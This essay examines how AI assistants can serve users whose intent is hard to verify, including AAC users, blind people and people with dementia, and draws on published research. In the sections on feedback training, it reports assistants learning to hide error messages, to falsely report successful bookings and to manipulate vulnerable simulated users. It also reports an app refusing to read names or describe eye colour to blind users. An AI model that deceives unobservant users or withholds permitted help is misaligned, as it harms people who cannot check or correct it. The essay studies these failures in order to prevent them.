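# Aligning AI assistants with users whose intent is hard to verify

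## Who these users are, and why their intent is hard to check

An AI assistant is aligned with its user when it does what that user wants. Most users help keep it aligned by saying what they want, checking the result and complaining if it is wrong. Some users can do only part of this, including people who speak through communication devices, blind people who depend on software to describe what is in front of them, and people with dementia, a brain injury or an intellectual disability. Their intent, meaning what they want said or done, is hard for an assistant to work out and hard for anyone to confirm afterwards.

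Late in 2024, a legally blind man photographed some cheese and asked an app whether it had any blue mould on it. The app, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, replied that none was visible, but a friend nearby saw some. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports the exchange, which comes from a two-week diary study of 20 blind and low-vision people. The man's question was clear and the app understood it, but the answer was wrong, and without his friend he would have had little except smell to check it by.

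### The loop and where it breaks

Assistants normally depend on a loop in which the user gives an instruction, the assistant acts, and the user inspects the result and corrects whatever is wrong. Each correction becomes a new instruction, so a poor start does little harm as long as the loop continues. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar division, in which a system has to settle what the request means, let the user steer how it reaches an answer, and leave the user able to check that answer. Even a truthful model fails the third requirement if nobody can verify its correct answers.

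Three kinds of tool matter here. Augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) covers methods and devices that supplement or replace speech, from picture boards to speech-generating devices. An AAC device speaks or displays messages that its user composes by typing, eye gaze, switches or picture symbols. A screen reader is software that turns on-screen content into speech or braille, one item at a time. A cognitive-support agent is an assistant that helps people with impaired memory, attention or reasoning to remember, understand, plan or decide.

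| Users | Where the loop breaks | Why |
|---|---|---|
| People who use AAC devices | Instructing and correcting | Every word costs seconds or minutes, and an objection costs as much as a request |
| Blind people | Inspecting | The result may be visible only, or slow to go through by ear |
| People with cognitive impairment | Inspecting and correcting | The person may not notice an error, or may notice and not object |

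The rows describe difficulties, and one person can have several. Someone with cerebral palsy may type with a switch and also see poorly. Dementia and sight loss both become more common with age, so an older person may have both. Many AAC users know exactly what they want to say, so slow output is not a sign of slow thought.

### How little gets through

Conversational speech runs at about 150 words a minute. *One Does Not Simply 'Mm-hmm'* (2025) reports that most AAC users communicate at 12 to 18 words a minute, but many are slower. Typing by eye gaze usually stays below ten words a minute, according to *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users* (Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2024). People who can use only a switch are slower still. In single-switch scanning, the software highlights rows of letters or icons one after another until the user presses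 the switch, then steps through the items in that row until the user presses again. *Telling tales* gives a rate of one to two words a minute for this method.

The best pooled figures come from *Text Entry Rate Of Access Interfaces Used By People With Physical Impairments*, Koester and Arthanat's systematic review of 39 studies. The last column below converts the review's averages into the time needed to enter a ten-word sentence.

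| Way of entering text | People measured | Words a minute | Ten-word sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 50 | 15.4 | 39 seconds |
| Physical keyboard | 164 | 12.5 | 48 seconds |
| On-screen keyboard with a cursor | 52 | 4.2 | about 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| On-screen keyboard with switch scanning | 34 | 1.7 | 6 minutes |

Individuals vary widely around these averages (the scanning users ranged from 0.5 to 6.5 words a minute), and the review predates large language models, which can speed up typing. Cai and colleagues' prediction system raised the typing speed of two eye-gaze users with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that takes away movement, by 29 to 60%. Even a 60% gain would raise a speed of ten words a minute only to sixteen.

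The assistant therefore has to guess more from less, and correcting a bad guess takes the user a long time. Entering "No, the other one" by switch scanning at the average rate takes well over two minutes, and by then the conversation has probably moved on. A user may reasonably let a near miss stand. In *It's Complicated*, Frisch, Wade and colleagues (2026) therefore want evaluators to separate the predictions that a user accepts as close enough from those the user feels compelled to edit. When control over the message conflicts with good timing, AAC users mostly choose control, according to *One Does Not Simply 'Mm-hmm'*.

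### Results that the user cannot inspect, or does not question

Blind users can usually give an instruction as fast as anyone, but they may have trouble checking the result. Hong and Kacorri (2024), in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, gave 12 blind and low-vision people an app that named packaged groceries and was right about three times in four. The participants handled each of 15 products, heard the app's label and judged whether it was correct. On average they caught about half of the errors, with wide differences between individuals, and they did not improve significantly in a second round with the same products. "If it's wrong, I wouldn't know," one participant said of an app she used in daily life. Participants could not always check a label by touch, because some products, such as cans of Coca-Cola and Diet Coke, feel alike.

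People do find ways around this. They compare a description with what they can feel or smell, retake the photo from another angle, or run it through a second app, according to *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025). *Misfitting With AI* (2024) adds that they first try a tool where little is at stake, and choose carefully when to ask a sighted person for help. Sighted users rarely have to do this work. The usual remedy of linking an answer to its source may not help much. *Beyond Alternative Text* (2026) presents a question-answering tool for scientific documents that keeps the original file and identifies the parts behind each answer, but the paper acknowledges that it has not shown this to be a practical way for blind readers to check answers. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) makes the more general point that the source, the output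 or the means of verification is often itself inaccessible.

Users with cognitive impairment may see the result and still not check it. To catch and report an error, a person has to remember what they asked for, compare it with what they got, notice the difference and be willing to mention it. Suppose a woman with dementia asks a cognitive-support agent to move her Thursday lunch to Friday, and it moves her dentist appointment instead. If she no longer remembers the request, the calendar looks fine to her. If she does remember, she may be so used to other people arranging her week that she assumes someone had a reason for the change. In both cases she says nothing, and the assistant can't distinguish her silence from that of a satisfied user.

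Standard tests of AI models would not reveal any of this. Vishwarupe and colleagues had two outside coders examine what alignment benchmarks score, and none of the 16 benchmarks measured whether an output helps its user check it. They treat deployed behaviour as depending on the model, the software around it and the setting, including who the users are. On that view, a score from sighted testers does not carry over to the man with the cheese, even if the model and the app are the same.

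### Clear, unformed and disputed intent

When an assistant struggles with one of these users, onlookers tend to conclude that the user's intent is unclear, but "unclear" can mean quite different things.

Often the user knows what they want, but the signal is poor. A signal is whatever the user produces that the assistant can observe, such as a switch press, a glance, a few letters or a photo. Cai and colleagues built a system that lets a user type just the initials of a sentence. A user might type "ishpitb" to mean "I saw him play in the bedroom", but the letters fit "I saw him play in the backyard" just as well. The user knows which sentence is right, and the assistant's job is to find it while asking the user for as few keystrokes as possible.

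Sometimes the user's intent is still forming. One participant in the diary study asked the app to describe the people in a photo before deciding what to ask next. Someone considering a move to a care home may be undecided for months. Whatever the assistant mentions or leaves out affects what the person decides. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can cause harm, though only with simulated users. Some of them were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking. A chatbot trained on their later ratings learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more of them went ahead.

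In other cases the user has given an answer and someone else disputes it. A son may insist that his mother does not really want to stay in her own house. He could mean that the message did not come from her, which is a claim about her intent that evidence can settle. For example, tests of facilitated communication, in which a helper supports or guides the hand of a person who is typing, have shown that the words come from the helper. If he instead means that she said it but is being unwise, he is disagreeing about what is good for her, and her intent is not in question. AI may well lead to more disputes over the source of a message. Frisch and colleagues warn that conversation partners can wrongly conclude that the AI, rather than the user, controls what the device says.

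A sensible response to one of these cases is a bad response to another. Offering to talk through the options is patronising to somebody who made up her mind an hour ago and has been trying to type her decision since. If a person is still undecided, prediction software will produce the most likely sentence as though he had chosen it. And if an assistant treats the son's objection as another clue to what his mother means, it takes his side without telling her.

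### Why ratings and corrections teach less here

Developers tune assistants partly on how people react to them. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer or rate highly, but those judgments can reflect only what the raters noticed.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) works out the consequences mathematically. Let G be the true value of what the assistant did. The standard theory assumes that people see everything and compare outcomes by G, with some random error. Lang and colleagues instead suppose that people see only part of what happened, form a belief about the rest, and rate by the value they expect given that belief. Ordinary training then maximises this expected value, written G_obs. If two outcomes look the same to the user, they have the same G_obs, however much they differ in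 G. A user who cannot see a photo will therefore give the same rating to a true description of it and an equally plausible false one. If the false one sounds more confident and the user takes confidence for accuracy, the user will rate it higher.

In an example from Lang and colleagues, an assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. A user who sees no errors may assume that all went well, so training on that user's feedback can reward the assistant for hiding them. The researchers prove that when such training settles on a policy that falls short of the best available, the assistant will make its results look better than they are, spend effort on making a good impression at the user's expense, or both. Accounting for what the user can and cannot see sometimes fixes the problem. In other cases, no amount of feedback would reveal what the user values. The fix also assumes that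 the developer knows what the user believes, which is a lot to assume when the user produces only two words a minute.

Williams and colleagues saw this effect in training. Their chatbot tried to book tickets with a tool that returned an error the simulated user could not see. Admitting the error brought poor ratings, so the chatbot learned to report a successful booking or suggest that the trip might not be a good idea. In a separate therapy-like set-up, only 2% of users were open to manipulation, and the model learned to identify them and treat everyone else properly. A language model had written these vulnerable characters as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. They do not represent people with cognitive impairment, but the experiment suggests that good average behaviour can hide bad behaviour towards a few people who do not object.

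How far this happens outside simulations is less certain. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a well-known experiment with human raters, probably should not count as evidence. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* attributes much of the result to apparent bugs. The code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. When the reviewers used full stories and a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the settings, without human raters, and they still accept that training on ratings from users, rather than paid annotators, has rewarded misleading behaviour in real products. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* describes a likely instance. For a ChatGPT update in April 2025, the company added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as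 a reward. Its early assessment was that this and several other changes may together have made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear.

In the diary study, blind participants gave the app an average of 4.13 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.76 for trust, although more than a fifth of its answers to their questions contained errors. The low scores came mostly from people who already had some idea of the right answer or could check it at once, such as a man whom the app sent to the wrong aeroplane seat. A developer who trained on those scores would learn about the seat error. But the app also misread medicine doses, such as giving 100 mg instead of 200 mg, and a user with no other way to read the label would have had no reason to give a low score.

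### Over-interpretation and paternalism

An assistant that cannot rely on its user to correct it can err in two opposite ways. One is over-interpretation, which means attributing to the user a more specific or elaborate meaning than the signal supports. For example, a woman selects the symbol for "drink" and her device says she would love a cup of tea with milk. She may be pleased with this, but she may have wanted water or been commenting on someone else's drinking. The risk grows as software moves from completing words to proposing whole sentences, a long-standing goal of AAC design. Frisch and colleagues caution that a high text entry rate can hide a loss of the user's own voice or autonomy.

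Paternalism means overriding or narrowing a person's choice for their supposed good. A paternalistic assistant understands the request well enough but gives the person less than they asked for. The diary study includes some similar cases. The app sometimes refused to read out names and addresses in participants' correspondence, and it would not tell one woman about eye colour in a photo, yet it read another participant a letter about his salary in full. The refusals probably had more to do with privacy than with anyone's welfare, so they may not be paternalism in the strict sense. The effect on participants was much the same, since they were denied information that a sighted person could have got by looking.

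Guarding against one of these failures can cause the other. An assistant that asks for confirmation at every step will rarely say something the user didn't mean, but each open question takes minutes to answer for a person who types with a switch, and being asked "are you sure?" often enough can talk people out of what they want. Both failures can also occur in a single sentence. A man selects "out", perhaps meaning the pub, but his carers think he is safe in the garden, so his device says that he would like to sit there.

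## Reading a weak or noisy signal

When a woman presses a switch to answer a question, her assistant interprets the press using a prior, meaning what it expected her to want before she pressed anything. Bayes' theorem is the rule for combining the press with the prior, and it shows how an assistant can overrule its user without any fault in the software.

### How an expectation outweighs an answer

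The theorem is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds describe what to believe about the user's intent before the signal arrives, and the posterior odds describe what to believe afterward. The likelihood ratio measures the signal's strength by comparing how often the user would give that signal if she meant one thing with how often she would give it if she meant the other.

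Suppose an assistant is 95% confident that a woman wants tea, so the odds that she does not are 1 to 19. Her yes or no comes through correctly 80% of the time, so she is four times as likely to signal no when she means no as when she means yes (a likelihood ratio of 4). If she signals no, the odds that she means it rise to 4 to 19, a probability of only 17%. If the assistant asks again, a second no raises the odds to 16 to 19, or 46%, and a third raises them to 64 to 19, or 77%. An assistant with no expectation either way would have put the probability at 80% after her first no.

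The 17% figure is correct if she does want tea 95% of the time, as expected. Over 1,000 teatimes, she would want tea on 950 and signal no by accident on 190 of those. She would not want it on the other 50, and would signal no on 40 of them. So only 40 of her 230 noes would be real. But if the assistant acts on the likeliest reading of each answer on its own, it brings tea all 1,000 times and she can't refuse. It is right 95% of the time, while an assistant that simply obeyed the switch would be right 80% of the time, so a comparison based on accuracy would favor the assistant that ignores her answers.

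When yes and no answers are equally reliable, a single answer can change the assistant's best guess only if the answer's reliability is higher than the assistant's prior confidence in that guess. The table shows the effects of different levels of reliability.

| Reliability of the signal | Likelihood ratio | Chance that one "no" is meant, against a 95% expectation of yes | Matching answers needed to reach 99 to 1 from a neutral start |
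|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1.9 | 9% | 8 |
| 80% | 4 | 17% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 | 32% | 3 |
| 95% | 19 | 50% | 2 |
| 99% | 99 | 84% | 1 |

The low figures are realistic for some users. *A Performance Evaluation of Nomon* (Bonaker, Vertanen and colleagues, 2022) mentions an interface built for inputs that are right only 65 to 90% of the time, such as brain activity recorded from outside the skull.

Unlike a yes or no, many signals do not separate the possibilities that matter. In the earlier example of a device that turns "drink" into a request for tea with milk, the symbol's likelihood ratio between tea and water is about 1, so the choice between them depends on the prior alone. If the prior comes from a language model, it reflects what other people usually say. The device then over-interprets the symbol, adding tea and milk because other people often ask for them. Software that expands a few initials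 into a sentence runs the same risk.

### When a strong expectation is justified

Strong expectations are often useful. If a woman has chosen tea at four o'clock nearly every day for years, a single no from an unreliable switch is probably a slip, and accepting it would often deprive her of something she wants. The assistant is right to give the expectation weight when it is based on her own choices in similar circumstances, and when things the assistant calls 95% likely happen about 95% of the time.

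A figure drawn from other people does not meet that standard. Even if 95% of the residents in a care home accept tea, she may be one of the 5% who never drink it. In that case every no she gives is real, but the assistant will still give each one only a 17% chance of being real. Her own records can mislead too. If the assistant brings tea whenever it expects her to want it, and records each cup as her choice, it will become more confident without learning anything about her.

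Refusals need particular care, because carers tend to offer things they expect a person to accept, so the prior is usually strongest against a no. One remedy is to cap the prior at 80% when the user signals a refusal. One no then gives even odds, which is a reason to check, and a second raises the probability of a refusal to 80%. But if she wants tea at 95% of teatimes, an assistant that gives way after two noes in a row will wrongly withhold it about 38 times in 1,000 and rightly withhold it 32 times. That seems acceptable for tea, since she can ask for it later, and without the cap she may have no working way to refuse.

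*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) defines understanding intent as giving the same answers to requests with the same purpose, however they are worded, and different answers to requests with different purposes. An assistant that always brings tea meets the first condition but not the second. The researchers tested five models on fluent paraphrases, which they made by translating requests through several languages and back. Larger models generally followed intent more closely, though the gains were uneven. This result may not hold for two-letter fragments or switch presses, but a developer could borrow the test by checking whether the assistant's action changes when the user's wishes do.

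Repeating the question may help less than the figures of 46% and 77% suggest, because they assume that each answer is an independent reading. If her hand is resting on the switch, or she misheard "tea" as "TV", her second no adds very little. Each repeat also takes effort and may suggest to her that her first answer was wrong. It is better for the assistant to reverse the question, so that refusing tea takes a yes, or to let her answer in another way, such as by looking at one of two cards.

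The assistant should also keep her signal separate from its own conclusion. Suppose the display shows only "probably wants tea", and a carer who also started out 95% confident that she wants tea treats this as new evidence. The carer then counts the same expectation twice, and the odds that she means no fall to 4 to 361, about 1%. If the display shows "signalled no once", the carer can weigh her answer against that expectation only once.

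### Measuring how reliable a signal is

An assistant can't use any of this without an estimate of how reliable the signal is. The direct way to get one is to ask questions whose answers the user and the assistant both know, such as whether her sister's name is Anna, and count how many answers come through correctly. If 18 of 20 do, the estimate is 90%, but with so few questions the 95% interval runs from about 68% to 99%. In the tea example, the probability that a single no really means no could then be anywhere from 10% to about 80%. Twenty questions can show that a person isn't answering at random, but they are too few to measure reliability precisely.

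Half of the questions should have "no" as the right answer. If 18 of the 20 had "yes", a switch stuck on yes would also score 90%. Counting the two kinds separately helps because some people find it easier to press for yes than to hold still for no, and the strength of a no as evidence depends on both accuracy rates. But each rate is less certain because it comes from only ten questions. Nine right out of ten gives an interval from about 55% to almost 100%.

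A wrong answer may also mean that the person misheard, was bored or was joking. Adults may reasonably resent being asked what colour grass is. Easy questions can also make someone's answers seem more reliable than they are. Someone who reliably answers questions about her sister's name may do worse on "Would you rather move your appointment than cancel it?" because the question itself is harder to follow.

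Practice tasks can collect the same information more gracefully. In *A Usability Study of Nomon*, Bonaker, Nel and colleagues (2023) worked with seven people with motor impairments on a single-switch system. Its tutorial highlights one target at a time and prompts the user to press the switch at a particular moment. Because the tutorial sets the target, the software can learn the user's timing while she learns the system. This measures how well she can operate the switch, but not how well her answers to spoken questions reflect what she wants.

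Whatever the method, the score soon goes out of date. Frisch and colleagues point out that people with ALS can change over the short term through fatigue or medication, and over longer periods as the disease advances. One woman with cerebral palsy in the 2023 study got acid reflux when she concentrated on pressing precisely, and she made more accidental presses the longer she went on. Charities that support switch users advised the researchers to limit each test session to ten minutes. Another participant normally used eye gaze but moved to a switch in bright sunlight, which interferes with the eye tracker. A score measured indoors in the morning, when the user is rested, may be of little use outdoors by late afternoon. Each score should therefore include the time and the equipment used, and the assistant should add a few questions with known answers when conditions change.

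It is harder to say what the assistant should do as a user's performance drops. Frisch and colleagues suggest giving the language model less weight when she starts making more corrections, and offering longer predictions when she is tired, which gives the language model more influence. They have tested neither idea with users. She may be making more corrections because the predictions don't suit what she wants to say today, or because her switch presses have become less accurate. Giving the language model less weight makes sense in the first case. In the second, Bayes' theorem gives it more weight as her signal weakens, so she has less influence over the result as she tires. A few items with known answers can help tell the two cases apart. If she still gets nearly all of them right, the predictions are more likely to be the problem.

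### Collecting presses until one option stands out

Ordinary switch scanning treats every press as certain. If the user presses while the wrong row is lit, the software selects that row. These mistakes are common. The 2023 study cites earlier work in which 15% of scans contained a timing error even after researchers had adjusted the settings for each person.

Nomon, the system in both of those studies, treats each press as evidence. *Fast and Flexible Selection with a Single Switch* (Broderick and MacKay, 2009) describes how it works. Every option on the screen has a small clock beside it. The hands all turn at the same speed but point in different directions. The user watches the clock beside the option she wants and presses when its hand reaches noon. Several hands may have been near noon at that moment, so the software raises the probability of those options and lowers that of the others.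 It then moves the hands so that the next press will tell the leading candidates apart.

The probability of an option c after presses at times t₁ to t_R is proportional to

p(c) × p(t₁ | c) × … × p(t_R | c)

Here p(c) is the prior, which in the original keyboard came from word frequencies in a large collection of British English. The other terms give the probability that this user would press at those moments if she were aiming for c. Nomon selects an option when it is 99 times as probable as the next most probable one, a threshold meant to produce about one error in 100 selections. Broderick made 1,714 selections with Nomon and had to undo three. A designer can set a higher threshold for actions where a mistake would be serious.

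The design limits the prior's influence on what the user can select. The formula adds one to every letter's and word's count, because an option with a prior of zero could never be selected, however many times the user pressed. Nomon also learns each person's timing. Someone who always presses a fifth of a second late is at no disadvantage, because only the spread of her presses matters. Bonaker and colleagues tested Nomon in 2022 with 13 people who did not use switches, and who operated it by moving their heads in front of a webcam to make their reactions slower. They wrote phrases of familiar words at 3.48 words a minute. When a phrase contained one word outside the language model's vocabulary, they wrote 2.32 words a minute, but the software did not replace the word with a more common one. Ordinary scanning slowed by a similar proportion.

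Results with the seven people with motor impairments were more mixed. Six tried selecting pictures, and four were faster with Nomon than with scanning. For writing text, one was faster with Nomon, two with scanning, and three were about the same. Six of the seven preferred Nomon. In the picture task, however, Nomon took 1.18 more presses per selection on average, and the person who preferred scanning "found it frustrating to click so many times." Four other recruits did not finish in time for publication, so the results may leave out people who needed longer.

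Nomon updates its model of the user by learning from her past selections, giving recent presses more weight. A shorter memory lets the model adapt faster as she tires, but makes it less steady because it relies on fewer presses. The original version waits until the user has made two more selections before learning from one, in case she undoes it, and then assumes it was correct. The woman with cerebral palsy told the researchers that she often left her mistakes in the picture task uncorrected, and software that learns this way will treat those mistakes as intended presses.

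### When speech is the weak signal

Speech recognisers also combine a signal, the sound, with an expectation about which words usually go together. Dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used in speaking, weakens the signal by making pronunciation imprecise. It can result from cerebral palsy, ALS, Parkinson's disease or a stroke. Aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, can make it hard to find words and form sentences, so speakers may pause for a long time, repeat themselves or start a word several times. Most recognisers learn from fluent speech, as *AS-ASR* (2025) notes. *AphaVoice* (2026) reports that word error rates on aphasic speech in earlier work ranged from 20 to 60%, with a mean of 38%. The word error rate is the number of words a recogniser gets wrong, leaves out or adds, as a share of the words spoken.

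Speech recognisers sometimes add words that nobody said. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's recogniser Whisper on recordings of people with and without aphasia. It found invented text in 187 of 13,140 ten-second segments, or about 1.4%, according to Healthcare Brew (2024). In an example from Koenecke (2024), a speaker said that a boy was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper added that he had killed a number of people. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), which reviews the work, reports that roughly 38% of the inventions were potentially harmful or misleading, and that recordings with long pauses contained more inventions.

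A pause contains no speech, so nothing in the audio constrains the model's predictions. The same review reports that Whisper large-v3, a later version, produced text for 40.3% of recordings without speech, often stock phrases from subtitles. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (Sayed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes invented transcripts as text that the audio no longer guides adequately.

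Developers can fix the most alarming cases. *CrisperWhisper* (2024), a version of Whisper adapted to transcribe speech verbatim, invented no harmful text on the aphasia recordings where Whisper had made things up. It got stuck repeating itself on ten of them, and its developers dealt with this by deleting implausibly short words.

Speech recognisers rely on expectation when they transcribe speech correctly as well as when they invent sentences. *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions* (Sailor, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recognisers by replacing a word or short phrase in ordinary recordings with silence and measuring how much less probable the right words became. The sound of a word had less than doubled its probability for 33 to 49% of the single words recognised correctly, depending on the system. For the fifth of correct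 words and phrases that depended least on their own sound, the recognisers still wrote the right words 76 to 83% of the time after the sound was removed. A low error rate did not show that a system relied on the sound, since the system with the lowest error rate was among those that depended on it least.

These words were correct, so prediction from context was helping. Some words are also so predictable that the sound could not have doubled their probability, and neighbouring sounds may carry clues. But the recordings contained ordinary speech. When a speaker's words are unclear and they want to say something the recogniser would not predict, it relies on context just as much but has less sound to correct it.

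Extra information about the speaker may not give a recogniser a better prior. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Moure, Pokel and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 11,218 recordings of dysarthric speech. Telling the models the speaker's diagnosis, or how clinicians had rated the speech, made little difference or increased errors. In closer tests on two models, another speaker's details did no better, and unrelated text of the same length increased errors almost as much. With clinical details in the prompt, one model, Gemma-4-12B, refused to transcribe about 24% of recordings, up from 2.4%, because it treated the recorded words as instructions to itself. It refused 52% of short utterances, such as commands to a digital assistant.

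Training on dysarthric speech worked much better, cutting one model's word error rate from 13.9% to 6.7% on speakers who weren't in the training data. The model learns from the recordings how dysarthric speakers sound, so it can get more information from the signal. Knowing a diagnosis does little to help it predict which words a person will use. The improvement may be smaller for severely affected speakers, since they contributed only 21 of the recordings.

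### Repairing the transcript

Many systems now pass the recogniser's output to a language model for correction. A model that sees only the text has no new evidence about what the person said. It applies its own expectations to words that the recogniser already chose partly by expectation. Moure and colleagues warn of "hallucinated correction", in which a model makes speech more fluent but changes its meaning, and consider this a particular problem for AAC.

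In *Towards Robust Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured the damage and the benefit of using language models to correct a speech recogniser's output. They gave the models the recogniser's five best guesses at each of 2,647 dysarthric utterances, with instructions to keep what the guesses agreed on and rewrite only the uncertain parts. The guesses carry some information about the sound because they tend to differ where it was unclear.

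| Repairer | Word errors, all transcripts | Word errors, transcripts that were already perfect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6% | 0% |
| General model, no extra training | 13.7% | 0.5% |
| Model trained to repair ordinary speech | 17.0% | 5.1% |
| Best model trained on dysarthric speech | 11.8% | 0.3% |

The model trained on ordinary speech spoiled transcripts that needed no repair, although some of the changes were harmless. Of the transcripts counted as spoiled, 37% included differences such as "do not" for "don't". On transcripts with errors, the model got more words wrong but came closer to the speaker's meaning on automatic measures. Zheng and colleagues take this as a reason to measure meaning as well as words, which is sensible, but an average can hide reversals. A model that improves nine sentences and changes "I don't want it" to "I want it" in the tenth may still score well.

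Repairing a transcript can also remove things that the speaker meant to say. *Mind the Pause* (2026) uses a model instructed to delete repetitions, fillers and false starts while preserving the meaning, and Zheng and colleagues cut a transcript off after the first occurrence of a repeated phrase to remove loops that the software had produced. Such edits make a lecture easier to read. But if a man with aphasia says "I want… I don't want soup", he may have corrected himself or he may still be looking for the word, and a cleaned-up sentence hides that uncertainty. A woman who says "no, no, no" may be repeating herself because everyone ignored the first one.

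The system in *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (2025) checks a corrected transcript before accepting it and goes back to the original if the correction fails, which is a good default. But it checks only that the answer has the right format and that the model has completed its reasoning steps, so a fluent sentence that the speaker never said can pass. For a user with dysarthria or aphasia, a safer system would change negations, names and numbers only when the recording supports it. It would also keep the original words on screen so the user can point to them.

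## Deciding whether to act, ask or wait

Even after reading a signal carefully, an assistant has only a probable interpretation and still has to decide what to do. Suppose a man types "cancel Friday" by eye gaze, and that day he has a physiotherapy session and a visit from his brother. His assistant infers that he probably means the physiotherapy. It can cancel the session, ask which he meant, or leave the calendar alone until he types something more.

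### When a question is worth its price

Four quantities decide between acting and asking. Let p be the probability that the assistant's best interpretation is right, L the loss to the user if the assistant acts on a wrong one, c the cost to the user of answering a question, and r the chance that the assistant is still wrong after the answer. Acting at once costs (1 − p)L on average. Asking costs c + rL, since the user pays for every question and sometimes gets the wrong result anyway. The assistant should therefore ask when

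(1 − p)L > c + rL

Put another way, it may act without asking once p exceeds 1 − r − c/L.

This kind of reasoning goes back to work in the 1990s on mixed-initiative interfaces, in which either the user or the software can make the next move. In 1999 Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's Outlook. It analysed each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Horvitz compared the value of acting and of not acting, both when the user wants the service and when the user doesn't. The two choices are equally good at the probability

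p* = H / (H + B)

where H is how much worse an unwanted action is than no action, and B is how much better a wanted action is than no action. If B is three times H, the software should act at anything above 25%.

If the software can also ask a question, it needs two thresholds instead of one. A needless question does less harm than a needless action, but a question also helps less than doing the right thing. LookOut therefore did nothing at low probabilities, asked in the middle range and acted at high ones, and users could set both thresholds. The thresholds can also change with circumstances. An unwanted interruption does more harm when the user is concentrating, which is a reason to require more confidence before interrupting, while a user in a hurry loses more if the software fails to help.

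### Users who will not catch the mistake

LookOut's mistakes were cheap. It opened a calendar window, and an office worker could see the window and close it in a second. For a user who may never find out about an error, L depends mostly on d, the chance that the user notices the error and undoes it:

L = d × (cost of undoing) + (1 − d) × (full loss)

The unit is the effort of answering one simple question, so c = 1. Suppose rebooking the physiotherapy counts as 2, and losing a session the man had waited weeks for counts as 40. If an answer always settles the matter (r = 0), the thresholds are as follows.

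| Chance that the user catches the error | Loss L | Act without asking once p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.9 | 0.74 |
| 80% | 9.6 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 21 | 0.95 |
| 30% | 28.6 | 0.965 |
| 0% | 40 | 0.975 |

A user who catches 80% of errors needs a much more careful assistant than one who catches 95%, but below 80% the threshold in the table rises slowly. A developer therefore doesn't need a precise figure for someone who misses many errors. It is enough to know that the user doesn't catch nearly all of them, as was clearly the case for the blind participants in Hong and Kacorri's study who caught about half of an app's labelling errors.

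The thresholds near the bottom are also hard to apply, because they require the assistant to tell 96% confidence from 97%. If it was right in 97 of 100 past cases, the 95% interval for its true accuracy runs from about 91 to 99%. A threshold of 0.965 is therefore little more than a rule to ask unless the assistant has a long record of being right about the matter in question.

The man with the Friday appointments also gets tired. Late in the day, the loss from asking him a question might rise from 1 to 3, and his answers may leave the assistant wrong 5% of the time. If he catches 30% of errors, the threshold for acting drops from 0.965 to about 0.845. The greater loss from asking accounts for 0.07 of the drop and the less reliable answers for 0.05. This result is uncomfortable because the assistant now acts on weaker evidence for someone who will miss most of its mistakes. At p = 0.85, both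 options are poor, with an expected loss of 4.3 from acting and 4.4 from asking.

Reducing the loss itself would help him more. If the assistant marks the session for cancellation but waits until the evening to ring the clinic, a mistake he misses might cost 10 on average instead of 40, since his wife or the clinic's reminder may reveal it first. L then falls to 7.6 and acting costs him 1.1.

### Steps short of acting

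OpenAI (2025) already favoured reversible steps in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. In OpenAI's example, a user wants old promotional emails deleted. The model should offer to archive them, and to show which newsletters it would unsubscribe from before doing so. OpenAI also preferred steps that the model can reverse by itself to steps that the user has to reverse, which matters a great deal to someone who types two words a minute. But archiving protects people only if they discover the error before they need the email, so the assistant should mention the change again later, when the person can deal with it.

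An assistant can also do less. When LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz argued that doing less, but correctly, still helps the user progress and avoids backtracking. By the same logic, a device whose user selects "drink" can say just "drink". The person the user is talking to can then ask which drink, as they would ask anyone else.

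A short list of choices takes less effort to answer than an open question, but it needs to include "none of these". Suppose the assistant gives the physiotherapy a probability of 60%, the brother's visit 25%, and something it has not thought of 15%. If it offers only the first two, a man who wanted to cancel a grocery delivery has to pick a wrong answer or say nothing, and the assistant can't distinguish a wrong pick from a clear instruction. In switch scanning, the last item takes longest to reach, so putting "none of these" at the bottom makes it the slowest answer to give. It should have a fixed place near the start or its own signal.

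Holding a draft for approval suits messages and purchases because they are hard to take back. But approval is easy only when there is little to check. A blind user must listen to the whole draft, and an AAC user may accept one that is slightly wrong rather than correct it. OpenAI warned in 2025 that asking people to confirm trivial actions could train them to approve everything automatically. The assistant should therefore ask about the uncertain part ("Cancel physiotherapy, Friday at ten?") instead of asking the user to approve a finished email to the clinic with that detail in its second paragraph.

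Waiting is often the best choice while the user is still composing. If the man has typed "cancel Fri" and is looking at the keyboard, his next few letters may make his meaning clear without any extra effort from him. Once he has finished, waiting has drawbacks, since the clinic may charge for a late cancellation and a conversation may move on without him. The assistant should weigh these against the drawbacks of acting and asking.

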